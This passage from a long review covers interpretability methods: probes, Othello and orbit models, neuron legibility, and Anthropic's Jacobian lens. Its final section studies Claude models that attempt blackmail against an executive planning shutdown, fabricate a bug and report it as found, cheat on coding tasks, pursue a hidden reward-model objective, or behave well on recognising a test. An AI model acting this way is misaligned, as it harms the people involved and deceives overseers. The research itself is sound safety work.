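The same check gives mixed results for language models. Probes on Llama-2's activations predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy. But a classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the conversations scored 92–98%, so the probes' accuracy is little evidence of what the model had inferred. Truth probes did better when tested on a new subject. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another correctly classified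 97% of statements about Spanish translations as true or false, while a classifier based on wording scored 49%.

A probe can also fail on statements similar to its training data. A truth probe for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, trained only on statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*", correctly classified just 7% of statements of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*". It was wrong so consistently that it was probably detecting whether the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than" statement false.

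### Training a network on small new tasks

These tests move a probe to new data but leave the network's task alone. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead trained the network itself on new tasks. They argue that, unlike probing, this can reveal which distinctions the network relies on. A few examples are always compatible with many rules, so the network has to favour some of them when it extends the examples to other cases. This tendency to prefer some rules over others is called *inductive bias*, and they call their test an *inductive bias probe*. For Othello, it works as follows:

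1. Assign each board position a label of 0 or 1 at random. Every sequence of moves that leads to the same position gets the same label.
2. Train a copy of the network to predict the labels of 100 sequences.
3. Record the copy's answers for other sequences.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, until there are 100 trained copies.
5. For each pair of sequences, count how often the copies gave both the same answer.

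The labels are random, so most of the copies' answers can't be right or wrong. The test measures which sequences the network treats as alike. One score, for *respecting* state, is high if sequences that lead to the same board get the same answer. The other, for *distinguishing* state, is high if sequences that lead to different boards often get different answers. Both are 1 for a perfect network and 0 for an uninformative one. A network that always outputs 1 would score 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing it. The scores depend only on whether two boards are the same, so they don't change if the researcher thinks in terms of "mine" instead of "black".

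Vafa and colleagues trained their own transformer on Othello, and 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves. Yet it did no better on the test than a transformer that had never seen a game:

| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

In four other types of network, training on Othello raised the first score and lowered the second.

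The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, since two different boards can allow exactly the same moves. The trained transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.625 for boards whose legal moves differed. All five types of network scored lower when the legal moves were the same. Networks trained to output the whole board often produced one that was wrong in places but still allowed the right set of moves. Tracking a disc that affects no legal move would do little to help a network trained only to predict moves.

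But this grouping accounts for very little of the low score. The transformer's overall score for distinguishing boards, 0.624, is almost the same as its score for pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves can make up only about 1% of the total. Most of the pairs that the network treated as too similar had different legal moves, and the paper doesn't explain why the network treated them that way.

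The test may be part of the reason. Two sequences that lead to the same board fill the same squares, so a network that ignored move order would respect state perfectly even if it had learned nothing about Othello. This may be why the untrained transformer did so well. The test also assigns labels at random, regardless of how similar the boards are. If a network represented all 64 squares perfectly, boards that differed by one disc would have similar activations, and the network would tend to give them the same label. It would then score lower on distinguishing boards even though its representation was accurate. The Othello test also used only the first ten moves of a game.

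### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that applies far beyond planets. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each sequence. Its predictions one step ahead had a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than predictions that each planet would stay where it was.

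Under Newton's laws, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers repeated the inductive bias probe with this state, replacing the random-bit labels with simple functions of the state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then trained it to predict the force itself, which has magnitude

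*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. First they gave the network the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of the eight planets in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also trained it on about 10,000 simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. As a comparison, the researchers gave a simple method the true state and the same training examples. The search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

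Vafa and colleagues say the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. It did fail to learn gravity, but all five samples came from one trained network, so some of the variety in these laws probably comes from searching for a formula in predictions that follow no simple law.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the force can't be worked out from positions alone. To allow for this, the researchers included two correct forces from every test system in the training data. Masses are constant within a system, so those two examples are enough to determine how the force varies with distance. The researchers also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again found the wrong law.

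### Is the concept missing, or did training not use it?

Vafa and colleagues read these results as evidence that the networks had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks rather than a single model of the world. Vafa's earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), had shown that networks which did well on the usual tests of world models could still fail at closely related tasks. The orbit result fits this reading well. After training on an enormous amount of data, the network predicted orbits almost perfectly, but it could not learn one of the simplest functions of the state from examples that were enough for another method.

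The other reading is that the network had the concept but the new training did not draw on it. Training adjusts whatever reduces the error most easily, which may not be the representation an evaluator cares about. Lampinen and colleagues saw something similar when new classifiers favoured an easy feature over an equally useful hard one. The Othello results support this reading. Edits show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation, yet a similar network scored no better than an untrained one on the inductive bias probe. A low score alone therefore doesn't establish that a network lacks the state.

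In an experiment from the same paper, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed to apply a law they knew.

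Defenders of world models have a stronger reply in the results on ordinary new tasks, which Vafa and colleagues also report. These tasks asked, after each move, whether the board had more black or white discs, whether black had more in the top or bottom half, and whether black had more along the edges. The transformer's accuracy was:

| New task | Untrained | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
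| Where black has more discs: top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether black has more discs along the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

All five types of network improved on all three tasks. None of the tasks is about legal moves, so a network that tracked only which moves were legal would have improved much less. The networks therefore transferred something about the board.

Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe also did better on these tasks, with correlations of up to 0.97, but they report the correlations without a sign. Calculating them from the scores in the paper gives the same sizes for accuracy (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96) but with a negative sign, so networks with higher combined scores did worse. The correlation stays negative for all three tasks when one untrained network with an extreme score is excluded. The probe may still measure something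 real about how networks extend a few examples, but these results do not support using it to predict which network will do well on a new task.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives defenders a theoretical argument by proving that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently diverse set of goals in an environment, including multi-step goals, must have learned a predictive model of that environment. This model can be extracted from the agent's choices of action. The theorem does not cover a network that has only one task, such as predicting legal moves, so it can't settle the dispute about Othello-GPT. It does support testing on varied tasks, because success on enough of them guarantees a world model, though a network that fails one task may still have one.

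Philosophers disagree about how much to conclude from the Othello edits. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Othello-GPT learned an internal model of the rules as well as the board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board that helps it predict moves, but says this is different from being able to learn new distinctions or discover new rules. The second view fits the evidence better, since the edits tested the network only on the task it already performed.

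### Ellipses instead of forces

A failure on a new task doesn't show what the network learned instead of the concept. To find out, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the orbit network in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, with a random initial embedding. Before training, the embeddings of neighbouring positions were therefore no more closely related than those of distant ones. After training, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its embedding had an *R*² of only 0.86. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit from these estimates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network without an accurate map of positions can't compute distances, let alone gravity. The orbit network's near-perfect predictions suggest that it represents position more precisely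 in some other form, but this form may be hard to use when the network is trained on a new task.

They then trained networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could see. They added some noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up into wild orbits. Linear probes gave:

| Past positions available | *R*² for force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
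|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to have used a method like Kepler's, fitting an ellipse and continuing it, while with only two positions its method seems to have been closer to Newton's. The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so ordinary training would favour it. If this is right, the orbit network had a concept well suited to its task, but not the one the researchers were looking for.

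The evidence for the Newtonian network is weaker than the 0.999 suggests. For a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's acceleration *a*, and so the force per unit of mass, is approximately

*a* ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δ*t*²

A network that receives the last two positions and accurately predicts the next one has all three terms. If one layer represents them linearly, a linear probe can read the two components of the force, even if the network never computes force as a separate step. Liu and colleagues did not edit the force inside the network or repeat the test of learning forces from a few examples. They expect a network that had learned Newton's law to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

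Other researchers have changed what the network is trained to predict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. All of them scored 100% on a standard test of predicting legal next turns, but their implied maps of the city differed in quality. The best results came from also training the network to predict its own next activation.

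Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, applied a similar idea to orbits. They trained some networks to report a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. These networks forecast orbits better, even though the forecasts did not use the extra output. In some comparisons, training a network to predict how its activation for each body would change over time also helped it learn forces from few examples. This suggests that the failure Vafa and colleagues found depends partly on the training method and is not a fixed limit of transformers. But in Christou and colleagues' experiments, a more accurate reading of a physical quantity did not always come with more reliable long forecasts.

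### Claims based on the board probe alone

With only the nonlinear board probe and its 1.7% error, an evaluator would probably have claimed that Othello-GPT represents the position and uses it to choose moves. The probe alone would not have justified this claim, but later experiments support most of it. Garg's floor shows that the network computes changes of colour, and the edits show that it uses the result, even on impossible boards. The claim must be qualified for the second half of the game, when the network often finds the legal moves before the full board is readable.

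*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes the Othello experiments as support for the idea that language models can internalise the rules of a complex system instead of memorising patterns. But finding the board state with a probe doesn't show that the network will apply that knowledge to every new question about Othello. Vafa and colleagues' networks applied it when comparing the numbers of discs, but not when extending arbitrary labels from 100 examples. Predicting how a model will behave on a new task therefore requires testing it on tasks of that kind, even after finding the relevant state inside it.

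## Single neurons read directly in image and language models

Probes and SAEs are tools that researchers train, and an SAE's dictionary can change from one training run to the next. A network's neurons, the units in its layers, are part of the model itself, so reading them would avoid that problem. Researchers largely gave up on reading neurons directly because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence and that most neurons are legible. Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence, and he calls his new view a working hypothesis.

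### Why unrelated things might share a neuron

A *polysemantic* neuron is one that seems to respond to several unrelated things. In a well-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls such neurons a roadblock for the first attempts to reverse-engineer that network.

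The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons must represent three features. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120° apart. When only the first feature is present, a later layer that reads along each direction gets 1 for that feature and −½ for the other two, and a cut-off at zero removes the negative values, leaving a perfect reading. When the first two features occur together, the activation is (½, √3/2), and each of them reads as ½ instead of 1. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 3 inputs in 10,000, so representing the third feature adds very little error.

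The neurons are harder to interpret because each one now varies with two or three features. Any features that rarely occur together can share a neuron, whether or not their meanings are related.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that in small artificial networks, the most common and important features get their own neurons, while rarer ones are increasingly in superposition, sharing neurons with other features. If large models worked the same way, reading single neurons would reveal common concepts clearly but rare ones only in mixtures. The study also found clear examples of both single-purpose neurons and superposition in language models.

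### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata thinks most of these mixtures are not arbitrary. He proposes that during training, a neuron keeps adding new cases close to the ones it already covers, which he calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". That phrase does not contain "iy", so the finished neuron looks polysemantic to someone who doesn't know its history.

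He has also reinterpreted the old examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, he now thinks the car-and-cat neuron responds to a V shape common to both. In another well-known case, he and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to be the network hiding "car" in a combination that later neurons could decode. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. (A *circuit* is a group of connected units that together carry out some part of the computation.)

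In his main experiment, he retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes of a kind designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features together, because the small versions would then have mixed unrelated features the most.

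This is fairly strong evidence about InceptionV1, but it is less clear how far it extends to language models, which have to represent far more than the contents of a photograph. The idea of offshoots also needs careful testing, because people can find a link between almost any two things. Watching a neuron acquire its functions one by one, as Cammarata did, provides better evidence than a plausible story about the finished neuron. In a stricter test, judges would rate how related a neuron's functions are, with random combinations mixed in.

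### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata compares several estimates of how many neurons people can interpret:

| Network | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Language model in OpenAI's 2023 project on automatic descriptions | About 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by the most generous measure |
| Improved InceptionV1, last layer | 99–100% of neurons easily interpretable |
| Qwen3-32B, an open language model | Roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

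The figures for Qwen3-32B come from preliminary audits, and they count *poles* instead of neurons. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

*a* = SiLU(*g·x*) × (*u·x*)

Here *x* is the input to the layer, and *g* and *u* are lists of weights. The function SiLU(*z*) = *z*/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed direction to the model's main stream of activations. Because *u·x* can be positive or negative, *a* can be too, and each sign is one pole. A neuron can therefore have two unrelated jobs even if both poles are clean. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

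The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much more orderly networks have become, because the models are newer, the tools are better, and the test has changed. The question used to be whether a description of a neuron met a set score, and now it is whether a person or an AI agent can recognise one main job for the neuron. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough indication and kept it in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without a number.

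### Removing the weakest activations

In November, Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. The researchers kept only the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by just 2.9%.

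If weak activations carried much of the computation, removing them all at once should have done far more damage, so the result supports concentrating on strong activations, at least for ordinary text. But loss is also a frequency-weighted average. If it was 2 per token before the pruning, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058, which would hardly matter if spread evenly across tokens. If the whole rise came from one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would go up by 5.8, and the model would typically give the right token about 1/330 of its former probability.

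A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, adjusting the number of neurons kept until the loss rose by the same 2.9%. In the four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
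|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. The 7.8% excludes one expert that is active for every token and that they did not prune. With that expert included, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. Each neuron could still be legible, as claimed, but someone explaining a large model's output would have to read a great many of them.

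Some of the apparent order may also come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only when measured on the tokens the router had sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. A neuron that receives only a narrow range of text has fewer chances to fire on unrelated text. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

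### What a description has to predict

Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They then group its activations into *modes* according to these connections, rather than relying on whether its strongest examples look alike. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Others had several, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare "Tornado" mode, which is easy to miss in a short list of examples.

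They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, another model used only the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this fairly easy. The description "ships" would probably pass for a neuron that fires only on the *Titanic*, since few random passages mention any ships. Passages about other ships would be a harder test.

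In a more demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% as much damage as the best possible replacement of this kind would have. A description that passes this test captures something the model uses, whereas the label scores that failed to separate trained networks from random ones measure only how well a label predicts activity.

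The descriptions were most precise for strong activations, in the top 3% and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, where neurons exerted most of their influence. Cammarata likewise says that the share of neurons with a single function depends on how far down the range one looks. In the small samples he has examined closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. Weak activations are usually responses to related subjects. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In some contexts, it detected that the next word would be "boat", which Cammarata's tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

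### Labels that change with the dataset

A neuron's label also depends on the texts or images a researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a single neuron in BERT could seem to mean different things on different datasets. The car-and-cat neuron Cammarata described shows how this can happen. Its strongest examples would be cats in a collection of pet photographs and cars in a collection of street scenes. A researcher who searched only one of these collections would label it a cat neuron or a car neuron and miss the V shape.

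Looking at a neuron's output can correct some of these mistakes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the fourth Gospel's author. The neuron appears to have two unrelated functions if judged only by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

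The neuron's automatic description, produced by the research organisation Transluce, doesn't mention "John". Transluce produced descriptions for all 458,752 neurons of this kind in the model. On Transluce's own automatic quality measure, they scored slightly better on average than descriptions written by people (0.61 against 0.55). But an accurate description of the texts that activate a neuron can still omit what the neuron does.

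Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence against frequent arbitrary mixing in neurons' outputs. It is weaker evidence about which concepts the model associates with those outputs, since a neuron can promote "John" without distinguishing the apostle from the software, which other neurons would have to do.

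### Unusual inputs

Safety evaluators care most about behaviour that ordinary text rarely brings out. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but argued that its value depends on the texts it is based on. The contributor suggested testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, strings known to make models behave strangely, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that holds on news articles might fail on any of these.

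Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire had agents write texts from the neuron descriptions alone, and these texts activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore work on some text outside the original data. However, the experiment used text written to fit the descriptions. A jailbreak might activate or silence a neuron without resembling anything in its description, and finding such cases requires starting from the unusual text.

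Other researchers doubt that clean neurons change much. *Media Monitor* gives three reactions from the MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

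### Clean neurons and the rule of the whole model

A model's rule may depend on several neurons together. Suppose an animal classifier has three neurons that accurately detect whether an animal is furry, lives in the sea and breathes air. It predicts that an animal nurses its young if the animal is furry, or if it both lives in the sea and breathes air. This rule is right for dogs and whales but wrong for sea turtles. All three neurons respond correctly to turtles, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the mistake, which lies in how the next layer combines them.

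Researchers can trace such combinations. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features and reproduce the model's behaviour equally well. This weakens one of the main reasons for training a dictionary before studying a model. But even recalling a fact can involve a large circuit. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represented something related to it. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token. If 3% of them were not understood, as in the Qwen3-32B audits, the explanation of a single token would have about 8,600 gaps.

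Some safety tasks don't require a complete explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE units had also done worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

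Neurons were also useful for comparing a model before and after further training. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison to study *unlearning*, which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An evaluator who only asked these models questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

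## Reading Claude's unspoken concepts during safety audits

One reason to look inside a model instead of only asking it questions is that it may have hidden knowledge. It may also behave well in a safety test because it has recognized the test. Anthropic encountered this problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Neel Nanda opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this work, as one of the case studies that had most influenced him.

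In 2026, Anthropic developed two methods that turn activations into words. The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of single words, and a natural language autoencoder produces a short description. Both have helped in audits of Claude, but it is easy to read too much into a word like "fake" or a fluent sentence.

### Taking "fake" out of a blackmail test

The clearest figures on evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 come from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a blackmail scenario like the one in the "desperation" experiment, in which an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the model down. From the model's activations they removed 28 directions, each associated with a word or word fragment such as "fake", "fictional" or "benchmark". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without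 the edit:

| Behaviour | Unmodified model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The drop from 71% to 3% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers built each direction to capture what makes the model say a particular word, so removing the directions should make the model use those words less, whatever it still represented about its situation. The blackmail figures are harder to explain that way, because none of the 28 directions concerns blackmail. They suggest that the model held back partly because it represented the scenario as artificial. That was not the only reason, since the edited model still declined in 167 runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

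The experiment doesn't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail a real executive. Deleting "fake" from the activations is not the same as giving the model a convincing situation, and "fake" isn't specific to tests. It also ranked high when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results and when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to plant an invented bug in some code, so removing it could change how the model handles dishonesty in general. Removing 28 unrelated directions of similar strength would help show how much of the increase comes from disruption alone.

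### From a small change to a word

The 28 directions came from the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026. They built it separately for each layer:

1. Choose a position in a text, and calculate how a small change to the activation there would alter the final layer's activations at that position and every later one. The result is a table of slopes called a Jacobian.
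2. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts similar to the model's training data.
3. Combine the average with the weights that the model itself uses to score each possible next word.

In symbols,

*J* = E[∂*h*′/∂*h*]  and  *v* = *uJ*

where *h* is the activation at the chosen layer, *h*′ is a final-layer activation at the same or a later position, E is the average, and *u* is the model's list of weights for one word. The result *v* is that word's direction. To read an activation, researchers score every word in the vocabulary, roughly by *v·h*, and look at the top of the list.

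The averaging separates a direction's general effect on what the model says from its effect in one text. If a text asks how many legs a spider has, a push along the "spider" direction affects the score for "eight". In most texts, the same push doesn't affect that score, but it makes the model more likely to mention spiders at some point.

An older method, the *logit lens*, skips the first two steps and applies *u* directly to the middle of the network. This assumes that every layer stores information in the same format, which is roughly true only near the end. The *tuned lens* uses a trained map from each layer to the model's final prediction, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps. The J-lens's own readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. It is unclear whether the lens fails to read those layers or there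 is nothing there to read.

In one example, a user says they took some Tylenol and "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the top words were "safely", "safe" and "maximum" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg. Only the number changed, so the reading reflected the danger of the dose rather than the surrounding vocabulary. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the top words for both doses were "pain", "now" and "feels".

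### Soccer, rugby and spiders

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and "Soccer" appeared strongly in the reading taken just before the answer. They measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions the activation contained and swapped the two amounts. For example, an activation with 3 units of soccer and 0.2 of rugby would end up with 0.2 of soccer and 3 of rugby, and nothing else would change. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby". When they repeated the experiment with other categories, the swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

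The method nearly guarantees this, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on what the model says. A better test uses a word that the model never says. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider before it can answer "8". Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer to "6". The researchers tested 50 such questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

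Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers. If the "ant" direction simply contained some "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also tested the same swap on several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China, as expected if the model uses the same concept to answer all three. Across sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They failed mostly where the original word had scored weakly before the swap, as number words did. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them in directions that don't match single words.

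When Gurnee and colleagues extracted the model's whole representation of a concept by another method, the part that the J-lens could read held only 6–7% of its variance. Swapping only that part put the new item in the top five 59% of the time, while swapping only the rest did so 5% of the time.

### A count that never appears

The model can also use a concept without the lens showing it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue them. It broke its lines in roughly the right place, which requires tracking the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens readings. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

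When the model was given a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever the task. After the researchers swapped it for "French", the model changed its answer about which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which also reproduces a small example on an open model, describes this as two routes for using the same fact, only one of which the swap disrupts.

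Gurnee and colleagues propose that the J-lens reads what the model can report and reason with flexibly, while well-practised processing happens elsewhere. They compare this to a theory of human consciousness in which information enters a shared "global workspace". The distinction matters to evaluators whether or not the comparison holds, because a harmful habit that training has made automatic might use no more of these directions than line-breaking does. The researchers can't predict which tasks will use them.

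### Words that turned up in audits

In the blackmail scenario, before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the top words included "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the shutdown announcement. Just before its turn, they included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model considering coercion. But the unmodified model did not attempt blackmail in any of the 180 runs, so reading these words as a plan would have predicted the wrong behaviour every time. One would also expect these words from a model that understands the story.

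Other findings are easier to interpret because they fit what the model did next. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. Before it had written anything about deception, "panic" ranked high at the comma where it changed its plan, and "fake" ranked high at the verb "add". When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the top words were "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Opus 4.5 then ignored the results without mentioning them, and the reading helps explain why.

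The researchers also studied models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave, including one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked high at the start of this model's response, and almost never did in a comparison model. But the signal was already substantial after the model had been trained on documents describing such cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. The words may therefore partly reflect the content of those documents. They would be a reasonable reason to look closer, but would not prove that the model intended to cheat.

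The second model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when a user asked it to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared in a comparison model. The researchers knew to count these two words. Most of the list was words like "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who didn't know the objective might have skipped past "bias".

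There is also evidence that filling the activations with such words can change behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They tested it without interruptions on long transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. On a second honesty test, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

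### Criticisms and replications

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache commented on drafts of the study, and their questions prompted some of its later changes. Anthropic published their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), in a collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In the same collection, Nanda reports independently replicating some of the findings on an open-weight model, so the basic effects are unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. The audits of unreleased Claude models are much harder for outsiders to repeat.

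Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge some of the most relevant criticisms for evaluators. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so a concept like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. A list containing "deceive" and "user" would not show who is deceiving whom. At some positions the top words make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise or concepts they fail to recognise.

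### One noisy position in a thousand

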